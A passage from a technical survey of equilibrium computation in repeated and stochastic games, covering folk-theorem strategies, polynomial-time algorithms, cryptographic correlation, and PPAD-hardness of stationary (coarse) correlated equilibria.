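4. Have everyone repeat the cycle forever. If player i departs from it, the others switch permanently to the strategy from step 1.

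Repeating the cycle gives each player an average of exactly xᵢ. A player who deviates may gain for one step, but one step doesn't affect an average over infinitely many, and the player's average from then on is at most pᵢ.

### The prisoner's dilemma

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player's punishment value here is 1, since the best reply to a defector is to defect. Permanent cooperation is therefore an equilibrium under the long-run average, and so are many less equal arrangements. For example, the players can repeat a cycle in which both cooperate for three steps, and then the row player defects for one step while the column player cooperates. The row player averages 3.5 and the column player 2.25, both above 1. The row player's best equilibrium average is 13/3, about 4.33, reached when the column player averages exactly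 1.

Under discounting, the one-step gain counts. Suppose both players cooperate until someone defects, and then defect forever. With the discounted total rescaled by 1 − γ, cooperating is worth 3. Defecting earns 5 now and 1 at every later step, so cooperation is an equilibrium if

3 ≥ (1 − γ) · 5 + γ · 1 = 5 − 4γ,

which means γ ≥ 1/2. The test is the same at every step because the future always looks the same. The threshold depends on the payoffs: Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013), in *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, use 2 for mutual cooperation, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for mutual defection, and get γ ≥ 1/3.

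A longer cycle may need more patience, since no player may gain by leaving it at any step. In the four-step cycle above, the column player is most tempted to leave at the last step of mutual cooperation, just before the step where they receive 0. Staying is then worth (3 + 3γ² + 3γ³)/(1 + γ + γ² + γ³), which is at least the 5 − 4γ from leaving only if γ ≥ 1/√2, about 0.71.

Permanent defection is a credible threat because it is an equilibrium. In other games, carrying out the threat can hurt the punishers. Burkov and Chaib-draa give an example in which a player who punishes averages −2, while one who ignores the deviation and keeps cooperating averages −1. The usual solution is to punish only long enough to cancel the deviator's gain and then return to the cycle. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a defector gains 2 and then loses 2 for each step of mutual defection, so one step of punishment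 is enough under the long-run average. A finite punishment also leaves the punishers' long-run average unchanged.

### Two players: a polynomial-time algorithm

Littman and Stone (2005), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Games*, showed that two players can carry out the whole construction efficiently. Two linear programs give the punishment values and strategies. A third can choose the payoff, for example by making the smaller of the two players' gains over their punishment values as large as possible:

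maximise t subject to Σ q(a) rᵢ(a) ≥ pᵢ + t for both players, with q a probability distribution.

Some optimal solution uses at most two joint actions, so the cycle alternates between them in fixed proportions. N can grow exponentially with the number of digits in the payoffs, but a strategy that counts to a million needs only a 20-bit counter. The players' strategies are therefore finite machines with short descriptions.

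In some games, including every zero-sum game, no feasible payoff gives both players more than their punishment values. A finite punishment may not deter deviations in these games, because a player who already gets only the punishment value has nothing to lose. But an equilibrium of the one-shot game is then easy to find. Each player computes a defensive strategy, which guarantees that player at least their punishment value. If neither player can get more than their punishment value against the other's defensive strategy, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

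Otherwise, suppose player 1 has a best reply to player 2's defensive strategy that earns more than p₁. These two strategies form an equilibrium. Player 2 must earn exactly p₂, since otherwise both players would earn more than their punishment values. If player 2 could gain by deviating, mixing a little of that deviation into play would again give both players more than their punishment values, contradicting the assumption.

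Repetition also makes it easy to find a Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff, a task that is NP-hard in one-shot games. When payoffs are long-run averages, one more linear program maximises this total over all feasible and enforceable payoff vectors.

The simplicity of these strategies helps, because against some programs a best reply exists but no program can compute it. Dargaj and Simonsen (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, proved that almost every two-player repeated game has such programs when payoffs are long-run averages. A game has them whenever some outcome gives a player a higher payoff than the lowest level to which the opponent could hold them with one fixed action.

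### Three or more players

With three players, two must punish the third together. If they randomise independently, a linear program can no longer find the harshest punishment, and the punishment may be weaker than a coordinated one. Suppose each player picks left or right. Player 3 gets 0 if the two punishers pick the same side and player 3 picks the other, and 1 otherwise. If the punishers both follow a coin toss hidden from player 3, player 3 gets 1/2 on average. If they randomise independently, they do best by each tossing a fair coin. They then both pick any given side with probability only 1/4, so player 3 gets 3/4 on average.

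*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2008) proved that the value of the best independent punishment is NP-hard even to approximate closely. The proof builds a game from the problem of deciding whether the n nodes of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Each punisher picks a node and a colour for it. Player 3 picks one of the punishers and guesses that punisher's node. Player 3 gets 1 if the guess is right, if the punishers give the same node different colours, or if they give two linked nodes the same colour. Otherwise, player 3 gets 0.

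If a valid colouring exists, the punishers can pick nodes uniformly at random and colour them accordingly. They never clash, and player 3 gets exactly 1/n. If no valid colouring exists and n is at least 4, player 3 can always get at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). If some punisher picks a node with at least that probability, player 3 guesses that node. Otherwise both punishers spread their choices almost evenly, so they pick every pair of nodes with probability at least 4/(9n²), and the expected number of clashing pairs is at least one. An algorithm that can tell these two values apart would therefore solve the colouring problem.

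The difficulty disappears if the punishers can secretly correlate their choices. They can draw one node and one colour at random and both play that pair. They then never clash, so player 3 gets 1/n whether or not the graph has a valid colouring.

Borgs and colleagues showed that there is no efficient general way to find an equilibrium that avoids these punishments, unless every problem in PPAD has a randomised polynomial-time algorithm. They take any one-shot game with k players and add a kibitzer, an onlooker who criticises the players. At each step, the kibitzer names one player j and an alternative action for j. If the alternative would have earned j more than the action j took, j pays the kibitzer the difference. If it would have earned less, the kibitzer pays j the difference. All other payoffs are 0. For example, if both players yield in chicken and the kibitzer names daring as the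 alternative for one of them, that player pays the kibitzer 7 − 6 = 1.

This new game is zero-sum, and every player can get at least 0. Each of the original k players can do so by choosing a best reply in the original game, and the kibitzer can do so by copying player 1's mixed action. Everyone's payoff is therefore 0 in every equilibrium of the repeated game. But if the k players ever used mixed actions that are not a Nash equilibrium of the original game, the kibitzer could name a profitable deviation and get more than 0. So in every equilibrium of the repeated game, the k players keep playing Nash equilibria of the original game.

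The argument also works for approximate equilibria. In an ε-approximate equilibrium of the discounted repeated game, the players' first step is a one-shot equilibrium with error at most (k + 1)ε/(1 − γ). Borgs and colleagues reduce this error by simulating the strategies for about 1/(1 − γ) steps, which finds, with probability at least one half, a one-shot equilibrium with error at most 4kε. Since finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player one-shot game is PPAD-hard, finding one of a three-player repeated game is PPAD-hard under randomised reductions, even if all payoffs are −1, 0 or 1 and ε shrinks only polynomially.

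The punishment value is known to be 0 for everyone, but independent strategies that hold the kibitzer to 0 are hard to find. Secret correlation would again make this easy. The players could draw their actions from any coarse correlated equilibrium of the original game, which a linear program can find. The kibitzer's expected gain would then be at most 0, because the kibitzer has to name an alternative before seeing what the players chose.

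These hardness results concern the worst case, and equilibria in many games don't require the harshest punishment. Andersen and Conitzer let each punisher mix uniformly over k randomly chosen actions. They then compute the most the punished player can still get and look for an outcome that gives every player at least that much. For three players with 100 actions each, payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and k = 30, their bound implies that the punishments almost certainly hold every player to 0.6 or less. A random outcome gives all three players more than 0.6 with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so the search takes about 16 tries on average.

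Andersen and Conitzer also tested a version that redraws the punishments after a failure. Among standard families of two-player games, it was faster than linear programming on eight and slower on ten, including random zero-sum games. Mild punishments generally fail in zero-sum games, where each player must get exactly the value of the game in equilibrium.

### Correlated punishment as a linear program

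Suppose the punishers can correlate their actions in secret. Let b stand for a joint action of everyone except player i, and let q(b) be its probability. Player i's expected payoff from an action a is Σ q(b) rᵢ(a, b), which is linear in q. Mixing several actions never earns player i more than the best single action, so the punishers only need to cap the payoff from each one:

minimise w

subject to

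- Σ q(b) rᵢ(a, b) ≤ w for every action a of player i;
- Σ q(b) = 1, with no probability negative.

The optimal w is pᵢ, and q is the punishment. The program has one unknown for each joint action of the punishers, so it is no larger than the payoff table. In the game of left and right, player 3 gets 1 − q(both right) from picking left and 1 − q(both left) from picking right. The best punishment sets both probabilities to 1/2, which gives w = 1/2.

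With this program in place of step 1, the rest of the folk theorem's algorithm works for any fixed number of players. But the punishers have to keep their shared random choice secret from the deviator. If player 3 could see the coin, they could always earn 1 by picking the same side. A mediator could keep the choice secret by privately telling each punisher what to play. Without a mediator, the punishers have to agree on a random choice while the deviator sees all their moves.

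### Encryption as a source of secret correlation

Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, use public-key encryption to find an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game in polynomial time for any fixed number of players. In public-key encryption, each person publishes a key that anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps a separate key that decrypts them. They assume that secure public-key encryption exists and that the players are polynomial-time machines with memory.

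The algorithm first computes a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, which gives every player at least their punishment value. It then builds a fixed cycle of joint actions with nearly the same average payoffs. The players repeat this cycle until some player j deviates, and then they do the following:

1. Each punisher generates a pair of keys and announces the public one through moves in the game, using some actions to stand for 0 and the rest for 1.
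2. One punisher picks a random string of bits, called a seed, encrypts it with each of the other punishers' public keys, and announces the results in the same way.
3. The other punishers decrypt the seed. At every later step, they all feed the seed and the step number into a pseudorandom function, whose output looks random to anyone without the seed. They use this output to select the same joint action from the punishment distribution q.

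The deviator sees every message but cannot read the seed or predict the next joint action. Halpern and colleagues prove this by comparing the actual punishment with an imaginary one that uses truly random numbers, against which the deviator can gain only negligibly. If the deviator did noticeably better against the actual punishment, the deviator's strategy would distinguish pseudorandom numbers from random ones or break the encryption, contradicting the assumptions.

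The players must be patient enough that the deviator's gains during the key exchange are negligible. If the exchange takes m steps and no payoff exceeds A, those gains are worth at most about (1 − γ)mA. With m = 10,000 and A = 1, this bound is below 0.01 only if 1 − γ is less than one in a million. The exchange takes polynomially many steps, so 1/(1 − γ) can still be polynomial in the size of the game, as in the hardness theorem of Borgs and colleagues.

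The two results are compatible because they consider different deviations. Borgs and colleagues require that no player can gain by switching to any other strategy, and a player with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and read the seed. Halpern and colleagues only rule out gains from strategies that a polynomial-time machine can carry out. This seems the more natural test if the reason for studying fast algorithms is that real players have limited computing power, but it makes the equilibrium depend on an unproven assumption about encryption.

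Halpern and colleagues also give a version in which the threats are credible. Punishment lasts for a limited time, after which play returns to the cycle. The players change keys regularly because, for any public key, some small program already contains the matching secret key, even if nobody could find that program efficiently. Changing keys limits what a deviator who happened to use such a program could gain.

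### Repeated stochastic games

Munoz de Cote and Littman (2012), in *A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games*, extend the method to two players who repeatedly play a whole stochastic game. Each round starts in the same state and continues after each step with probability γ. The players care about their average payoff per round, so they can punish a deviation in one round during all later ones. Only the punishment values at the starting state matter, and value iteration approximates them. A stochastic game that never restarts is harder, because a deviation can occur in any state and its immediate gain still counts.

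The algorithm, called FolkEgal, looks for the egalitarian payoff, the feasible point x that maximises

min(x₁ − p₁, x₂ − p₂).

A payoff table for a round would need a row for every strategy, so FolkEgal cannot use the earlier linear program directly. It treats the two players as a single planner who maximises w times player 1's reward plus (1 − w) times player 2's. Each weight w defines a Markov decision process whose solution gives a point on the boundary of the feasible set.

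The search starts with the point R that is best for player 1 and the point L that is best for player 2. If player 1 gains no more than player 2 over their punishment values even at R, then R is the egalitarian payoff, and L is the answer in the opposite case. Otherwise, the algorithm repeats these steps:

1. Find the weight at which L and R score equally, w = (L₂ − R₂) / ((L₂ − R₂) + (R₁ − L₁)).
2. Solve the Markov decision process for this weight to get a point P.
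3. If P scores no better than L and R, stop. The egalitarian payoff lies on the line between L and R, and the players reach it by alternating between the two in the right proportion.
4. Otherwise, replace R with P if player 1 gains more than player 2 at P, or L with P if player 2 gains more, and return to step 1.

At each stage, the unexplored part of the feasible set lies in a triangle with L and R as two of its corners. Each iteration at least halves the triangle's area. In a triangle of area ν, no point is further than √(2ν) from the longest side, so stopping early and using the best point on that side gives an error of at most √(2ν). If the first triangle has area ν₀, the error is at most ε after log₂(2ν₀/ε²) iterations. For ν₀ = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 28 iterations. The total running time is polynomial, though it also grows with 1/(1 − γ) because of value iteration.

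If the egalitarian payoff gives both players more than ε above their punishment values, FolkEgal enforces it with threats. Otherwise, it returns the players' defensive strategies, which works in zero-sum games but can fail in others. For example, if player 2's payoff is always 0, every strategy is defensive for player 2, and player 1 may gain a lot by abandoning its own defensive strategy. Keeping the egalitarian plan and threatening permanent punishment would avoid this problem, since the folk theorem doesn't require a strict gain.

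Munoz de Cote and Littman tested FolkEgal on five small grid games, in which two players move at the same time and try to reach goals worth 100. A player loses 1 for each move (10 in the asymmetric game) and nothing for standing still, and γ is 0.95. They compared FolkEgal with three versions of value iteration. In the "security" version, each player assumes the other is hostile, and in the "friend" version, each assumes the other will help. The third version, CE-VI, computes a correlated equilibrium at each state. The table gives the two players' expected payoffs.

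| Game | Security | Friend | CE-VI | FolkEgal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 0, 0 | 45.7, 45.7 | 82.8, 82.8 | 82.8, 82.8 |
| Chicken | 43.7, 43.7 | 42.7, 42.7 | 88.3, 43.7 | 83.6, 83.6 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 46.5, 46.5 | 46.0, 46.0 | 46.5, 46.5 | 88.8, 88.8 |
| Compromise | 0, 0 | −20, −20 | 68.2, 70.1 | 78.7, 78.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0, 0 | −200, −200 | 32.1, 42.1 | 37.2, 37.2 |

The prisoner's dilemma shows the largest improvement. Each player can race for a shared goal in the centre or walk one step further to a private goal. Under CE-VI both players race, and each has an even chance of winning. Munoz de Cote and Littman expected FolkEgal to send both players to their private goals, but it found a slightly better solution, in which one player walks to the shared goal and waits beside it until the other is also ready to score. The players swap roles between rounds.

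In the asymmetric game, FolkEgal mixes CE-VI's solution with a plan that gives payoffs of (85, −10), which the players use in about one round in ten. Player 2 would refuse that plan in a single round but accepts it as part of a mix that gives player 2 an average of 37.2. The total payoff barely changes, from 74.2 to 74.4, so the gain is almost entirely in fairness.

FolkEgal has an advantage in these comparisons because it can use threats and alternation across rounds, while the other methods plan only a single round. CE-VI reached a Nash equilibrium in all five games, although it is not guaranteed to do so and fails to converge in some other games.

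## Stationary equilibria: why they exist and why they are hard to compute

Stationary strategies require no memory of past play, whereas punishing deviations requires players to remember them. Zero-sum discounted games always have optimal stationary strategies. Fink and Takahashi proved in 1964 that every finite discounted game has a stationary Nash equilibrium, whatever the rewards and the number of players, but their theorem does not provide a fast way to find one.

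### A fixed point that always exists

Fink's proof relies on Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. A player's best replies to a profile of stationary strategies are the stationary strategies that do as well as possible against it from every state. A best reply may mix a state's optimal actions in any proportions, so each player's best replies form a convex set. Kakutani's theorem then implies that some profile is a best reply to itself, which makes it a Nash equilibrium from every state.

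Deng, Mguni and colleagues (2021), in *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replaced these sets with a continuous function, as Nash had done for one-shot games. Let gᵢ(s, a) be player i's gain, starting from s, from always choosing a in s and changing nothing else, or 0 if that would be a loss. The function changes each probability πᵢ(s, a) to

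( πᵢ(s, a) + gᵢ(s, a) ) / ( 1 + Σ gᵢ(s, b) ),

where the sum runs over all of i's actions b in s. Probability shifts towards actions that would earn more. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a profile that this function leaves unchanged, and any such profile is an equilibrium. The reason is that in every state, at least one action that the player uses has a gain of 0. Its probability would fall unless the denominator were 1, so all the gains in that state must be 0. As in strategy iteration, a player who cannot gain by changing the choice in one state cannot gain by changing several.

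The function also changes slowly enough to allow a search over a grid. If two profiles differ by at most d in every probability, their images differ by at most

9nS²A²R · d / (1 − γ)²,

for n players, S states, at most A actions per player and rewards up to R. With two players, ten states, two actions each, R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the factor multiplying d is 720,000. An algorithm can divide the space of profiles into cells small enough for this bound, and follow a path from cell to cell until it ends near a fixed point. The path is one of the lines in the network that defines PPAD.

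Finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is therefore in PPAD, even if the allowed error is exponentially small. It is also PPAD-hard, because one-shot games are a special case. Deng and colleagues point out that a problem in PPAD is very unlikely to be NP-hard, since that would make NP and coNP equal. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria are no harder to find, because every stationary Nash equilibrium is one.

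### Why value iteration fails

Value iteration solves zero-sum games, but Deng and colleagues cite a proof by Zinkevich and co-authors that methods of this type cannot find stationary Nash equilibria in general. A turn-taking game from Zinkevich and co-authors, with γ = 3/4, shows the difficulty. The numbers are the rewards of player 1 and player 2.

| State | Who acts | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|---|
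| 1 | Player 1 | 1, 0, and stay in state 1 | 0, 3, and go to state 2 |
| 2 | Player 2 | 3, 1, and stay in state 2 | 0, 0, and go to state 1 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send too. But if player 2 always sends, player 1 prefers to keep, and if player 1 always keeps, player 2 prefers to keep too. So no pair of deterministic stationary strategies is an equilibrium, although zero-sum turn-taking games always have such an equilibrium.

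In the only stationary equilibrium, player 1 sends with probability 2/3 and player 2 sends with probability 5/12. Keeping forever is worth 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 to player 1, who will mix only if sending is also worth 4. State 2 must then be worth 16/3 to player 1. If player 2 sends with probability q, this requires

16/3 = (1 − q)(3 + ¾ · 16/3) + q(0 + ¾ · 4) = 7 − 4q,

so q = 5/12. The same calculation for player 2 fixes player 1's probability at 2/3.

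Both actions in state 1 are worth exactly 4 to player 1, so player 1's values don't determine the probability 2/3. Value iteration chooses the action in state 1 by comparing those two values, so it cannot find the right mixture. That mixture depends on what player 2 needs in state 2, which depends on what happens in state 1. It is also hard to determine whether a game has an equilibrium without randomisation. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that this question is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

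### Correlation does not help

In one-shot games, a mediator makes the problem easy by removing the products of different players' probabilities. One might expect the same in stochastic games. Suppose a stationary mediator recommends the joint action a in state s with probability x(s, a). Player i's expected total from s is then

Vᵢ(s) = Σ x(s, a) [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′) ].

The value Vᵢ(s′) depends on the mediator's probabilities in s′, so the equation still contains products of unknowns, now from different states. If play could never return to an earlier state, an algorithm could work backwards and compute Vᵢ(s′) before reaching s. (Time-dependent rules allow this in every game, because the step number never repeats.) In a game with loops, a stationary rule has to satisfy all the equations at once.

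Daskalakis and colleagues used turn-taking games to prove that this difficulty is real. In such a game, only one player acts in each state, so only that player's part of a mediator's joint recommendation matters. If the players instead randomise independently, with the same individual probabilities, the distribution of play and the payoff from every deviation stay the same. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium therefore becomes a stationary Nash equilibrium with the same payoffs, which researchers call equilibrium collapse. Any proof that Nash equilibria are hard to compute in turn-taking games thus also applies to coarse correlated equilibria.

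They then proved that, for some constant ε > 0, finding a stationary Nash equilibrium with error ε from every state is PPAD-hard in turn-taking games with two players and γ = 1/2. Stationary coarse correlated equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria in these games, so they are equally hard to find, as are correlated equilibria, which satisfy stricter conditions. Unless PPAD problems are easy, the result also rules out fast learning algorithms, because a computer that knows the game could simulate the players while they learn.

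### How a gate becomes part of a game

The proof translates circuits into games. Daskalakis and colleagues start from generalised circuits, whose nodes hold numbers between 0 and 1 and whose gates add, subtract, scale or compare them, up to a small tolerance. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2024), in *Pure-Circuit*, introduced a simpler PPAD-complete problem, in which each node must receive the value 0, 1 or ⊥ ("undecided"). One version uses three kinds of gate:

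- NOT has one input and one output. It turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0.
- OR has two inputs. Its output must be 1 if either input is 1, and 0 if both are 0.
- PURIFY has one input and two outputs. Both outputs copy an input of 0 or 1. If the input is ⊥, at least one output must still be 0 or 1.

NOT and OR impose no other conditions when an input is ⊥. The wires may form loops, so there may be no gate to evaluate first. For example, three NOT gates in a ring have no solution in zeros and ones, but setting every wire to ⊥ is a solution. PURIFY gates rule out this all-⊥ solution in larger circuits.

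In the game, each node becomes a state with two actions, 0 and 1. The probability p of action 1 encodes the node's value: 0 if p is at most 1/4, 1 if p is at least 3/4, and ⊥ in between. In a NOT gate for a turn-taking game, player B acts in the input state u, and player A acts in the output state v. Setting γ = 1/16 keeps the arithmetic simple.

- In u, player A receives 1 if B chooses action 1 and nothing otherwise.
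- In v, player A receives nothing immediately. Action 0 leads to u, and action 1 leads to a final state that pays A 1/2 at every step.

With totals rescaled by 1 − γ, state u is worth between (15/16)p and (15/16)p + 1/16 to player A, whatever happens after u. If B's node has the value 0, then p ≤ 1/4 and u is worth at most 19/64, about 0.30, so A prefers the final state and chooses action 1. If B's node has the value 1, then p ≥ 3/4 and u is worth at least 45/64, about 0.70, so A chooses action 0, and in both cases A's choice is the opposite of B's value.

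The gate also works in an approximate equilibrium. The two destinations differ by at least 13/64 in value, and A reaches them one step later. Choosing the worse one with probability at least 1/4 therefore lowers A's payoff by at least 1/4 · 1/16 · 13/64, about 0.003. If the equilibrium's error is smaller than that, A's state still encodes the right answer.

Only A's incentives matter in this gate, and B provides the signal. For v to be the input of another gate, B must respond to it. The states along every wire must therefore alternate between the two players, and one gate's rewards must not interfere with another's. These conflicts would not arise if each state had its own player. To use only two players, Daskalakis and colleagues first convert the circuit into an equivalent one in which the gates never conflict.

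### Equilibrium from every state or on average

In that argument, A has no profitable deviation in any game that starts at v. A weaker definition requires only that no player can gain on average by deviating when the starting state is drawn from μ. The weaker definition is the natural one for learning, since players cannot learn how to behave in states they never reach.

If all S states are equally likely starting points, an error that lowers a player's payoff by 0.003 from one state may lower it by only 0.003/S on average. Daskalakis and colleagues therefore proved that the weaker version is PPAD-hard when the allowed error is c/S for some constant c. At that accuracy, even one faulty gate would give some player a profitable deviation. With a constant allowed error, an equilibrium could get a small share of the gates wrong, so the proof works only if satisfying nearly all the gates is as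 hard as satisfying all of them.

This is the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture, which Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein proposed in 2016. The conjecture is that, for some constant δ > 0, it is PPAD-hard to satisfy all but a share δ of a circuit's gates. (The name refers to the PCP theorem, which gives a similar guarantee for NP-hard problems.) *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) proves that the versions for generalised circuits and for Pure-Circuit are equivalent. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (2026) gives explicit values of δ above which particular versions can be solved in polynomial time.

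OpenAI's proof in the *OpenAI Math Collection* covers the original formulation, which also requires the translation to make the problem only slightly longer. With this theorem, stationary equilibria are PPAD-hard to find at constant accuracy under both definitions. Some authors still state their results conditionally. For example, *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) mentions OpenAI's announcement but keeps the conjecture as an assumption.

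### One player controls every transition

The proofs described so far leave open whether coarse correlated equilibria are hard to compute only when they collapse to Nash equilibria. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues settled this in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (July 2026). They studied two-player games in which one player, the controller, determines the next state, while both players affect the rewards. They proved that finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, even though the equilibria need not collapse to Nash equilibria.

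It is harder to build gates in such a game. The controller now chooses the next state everywhere, so the two players can no longer take turns sending and receiving signals. The mediator may also correlate their actions, so the players' individual probabilities do not fully describe what happens in a state. The construction uses the same rewards in every state that represents a node:

- the other player receives 1 for matching the controller's action and 0 otherwise;
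- the controller receives 1 if the other player chooses action 1 and 0 otherwise.

Let q be the probability that the controller chooses action 1, and let p be the probability that the other player does. As before, p encodes the node's value. Two mechanisms, which the paper calls gadgets, connect p in one state to p in the next.

The controller-forcing gadget makes the controller's choice almost deterministic. The controller's action affects only where play goes next, not its immediate reward. If one destination is worth at least 1/256 more than the other, choosing the worse one with probability above 1/16 lowers the controller's payoff by more than 1/16 · 1/16 · 1/256 = 1/65,536. In an equilibrium with an error smaller than this, the controller must therefore choose the better destination with probability at least 15/16.

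The copy gadget then passes this choice to the other player. Suppose q is at least 15/16 but p is at most 3/4. The other player matches the controller with probability at most q − 1/8, but would match with probability q by always choosing action 1. A player who deviates from a coarse correlated equilibrium gives up the mediator's recommendations in every state, which could lower the payoff from later steps by up to 1/16. The deviation still gains at least 15/16 · 1/8 − 1/16 = 7/128, about 0.055. So p must exceed 3/4 if q is at least 15/16, and by the same argument p must be below 1/4 if q is at most 1/16.

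To build each gate, we then only have to choose the right destinations for the controller. The numbers below are the controller's values for final states, where play stays forever.

| Output state of | Action 0 leads to | Action 1 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input state | 1/2 |
| OR | 21/64 | one of the two input states, at random |
| PURIFY, first output | 89/128 | the input state |
| PURIFY, second output | 39/128 | the input state |

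The NOT gate uses the same comparison as the turn-taking game. PURIFY compares the input's p with a high threshold and a low one. Its first output is 0 whenever p is at most 2/3, and its second output is 1 whenever p is at least 1/3. Every p satisfies at least one of these conditions, so at least one output always has a definite value.

Farina and colleagues prove that finding strategies that form an equilibrium from every state is PPAD-hard for any error below 1/65,536, with γ = 1/16 and two actions per player. Their theorem extends to any fixed γ between 1/16 and 1 by letting play stay in the same state with some probability at each step, which slows the game without changing the players' incentives.

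They also give an example in which the correlation is essential. In one state, the mediator recommends action 1 to both players with probability 1/5 and action 0 to both with probability 4/5, so their actions always match. If the players randomised independently with the same probabilities, they would match only 68% of the time. This would not be a Nash equilibrium, because one player could do better by always choosing action 0, which would match the other's action 80% of the time.

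Correlation causes a further problem if the equilibrium only has to hold on average. The other player might fail to copy the controller in some states but match so well in others that ignoring the mediator would bring no gain. To prevent this, Farina and colleagues give the controller a small bonus λ whenever the two actions differ. The controller can then gain by ignoring the mediator and drawing actions independently with the same probability q, which breaks the correlation but leaves the path of play unchanged.

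Let G be the other player's gain from always choosing the controller's more likely action, and H the controller's gain from drawing independently. They prove that

G + H/λ = Σ d(s) · ( max(q, 1 − q) − [ qp + (1 − q)(1 − p) ] ),

where q and p are the probabilities in state s, and d(s) is the discounted share of time that play spends there. No term in the sum is negative, and each state where copying fails contributes at least 7/32 times d(s). If copying fails too often, at least one of the players can therefore profit by deviating. With PCP-for-PPAD, this gives hardness at constant accuracy. The proof that doesn't use PCP-for-PPAD has to shrink λ as the number of states grows, and it gives hardness only for errors below a constant divided by S².

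### A shared seed makes the problem easy

The problem becomes easy if the mediator draws a single random seed before the game begins. The mediator uses the seed to choose a profile of stationary strategies, which the players then follow in every state. Farina and colleagues explain that a coarse correlated equilibrium of this kind is easy to compute when one player controls the transitions.

Let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time in which play is in state s and the controller chooses action a. These numbers satisfy linear equations,

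Σ d(s′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) d(s, a) for every state s′,

where the first sum runs over a and the second over s and a. Any non-negative solution corresponds to a stationary strategy, which chooses a in s with probability proportional to d(s, a). If the other player chooses b in s with probability y(s, b), player i's expected payoff is

Σ d(s, a) y(s, b) rᵢ(s, a, b).

This is linear in each of d and y when the other is fixed. Both players can therefore use standard no-regret algorithms, which adjust a strategy round by round until its average payoff is nearly as high as that of the best fixed strategy in hindsight. After enough rounds, the players can use the seed to pick a past round at random and repeat their strategies from that round. Neither player can then gain much by ignoring the seed and choosing a fixed strategy.

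The seed correlates the players' actions across states and across visits to the same state. A stationary mediator cannot do this, because it draws a new recommendation at every visit from a distribution that depends only on the current state. Averaging the selected profiles state by state would lose the correlation, and the result might no longer be an equilibrium.

The hardness theorem also makes it unlikely that a version of Shapley's contraction argument exists for stationary coarse correlated equilibria. Farina and colleagues had considered treating the mediator and an imagined deviator as opponents in a zero-sum game, but the incentive conditions link different states in a way that ordinary zero-sum games do not allow. A well-behaved contraction would place the problem in PLS, the class of problems that a local search for improvements can solve. Since the problem is PPAD-complete, all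 of PPAD would then lie inside PLS, which would be very surprising.

### The best stationary equilibrium

Finding the best stationary equilibrium is harder still. Gan and Majumdar (2025) proved in *Value-Set Iteration* that, unless P = NP, there are positive constants ε and δ for which no polynomial-time algorithm can always find an (ε, δ)-optimal stationary correlated equilibrium. The problem therefore remains hard even when each player is allowed to gain up to δ by disobeying the mediator. The theorem holds for every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, even with only two players besides the mediator, at most four actions each and three steps.

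Loops cannot be the cause here. In a game of three steps, an algorithm can find some correlated equilibrium by working backwards. The difficulty comes from having to choose one rule for a state that play can reach in several ways. Suppose a game starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A, player 1 can stop and take 0.6 or continue to state X. In B, player 2 has the same choice. In X, both players choose left or right. Player 1 gets 1 if both choose left, player 2 gets 1 if both choose right, and all other payoffs are 0. (Ignore discounting.)

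If the mediator recommends left to both players in X with probability x, then X is worth x to player 1 and 1 − x to player 2. No x makes both values at least 0.6, so one of the players will stop, even if each tolerates a loss of 0.05. A mediator who remembers the starting state can recommend left after A and right after B, so both players continue. In a larger game, many states may be shared in this way, and the rule for each one must work for every route into it. This resembles satisfying a logical formula, where a variable must have the same value wherever it appears.

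Knowing the step number doesn't help in this example, because play always reaches X at the second step. Similarly, Gan and Majumdar note that their hardness result also covers time-dependent rules, because each state in their construction is reachable at only one step.

### Special classes with fast algorithms

If all players share the same reward, they can act as a single planner who chooses joint actions. An optimal strategy for the resulting Markov decision process is a stationary Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by deviating from a plan that already maximizes the shared reward.

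Potential games generalise this idea. In a stochastic potential game, there is a function Φ of the stationary strategies such that, whenever one player changes strategy, Φ changes by exactly as much as that player's expected total. A simple algorithm finds an equilibrium with error ε on average over the starting states. While some player can gain more than ε, that player switches to a best reply, and Φ rises by more than ε. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and totals are rescaled to the same range, one player's switch changes Φ by at most 1. It takes at most m switches to get from any strategy profile of m players to any other, so Φ can vary by at most m, and the algorithm stops after at most m/ε switches. With three players and ε = 0.01, the switches require solving at most 300 Markov decision processes, and checking whether anyone can still gain takes further computation. A stochastic game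 may not be a potential game even if the rewards in each state form a one-shot potential game, because actions also affect the next state.

Computation is also easy when one player controls the transitions and only the other players' actions affect the rewards. Farina and colleagues observe that an algorithm can compute a coarse correlated equilibrium for the other players in each state separately, and then solve a Markov decision process for the controller.

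A two-player zero-sum game with a single controller reduces to one linear program. If the controller is the maximiser, the program is

maximise Σ w(s)

subject to

- w(s) ≤ Σ d(s, a) r(s, a, b) for every state s and every action b of the minimiser;
- the linear equations for d, with no d(s, a) negative.

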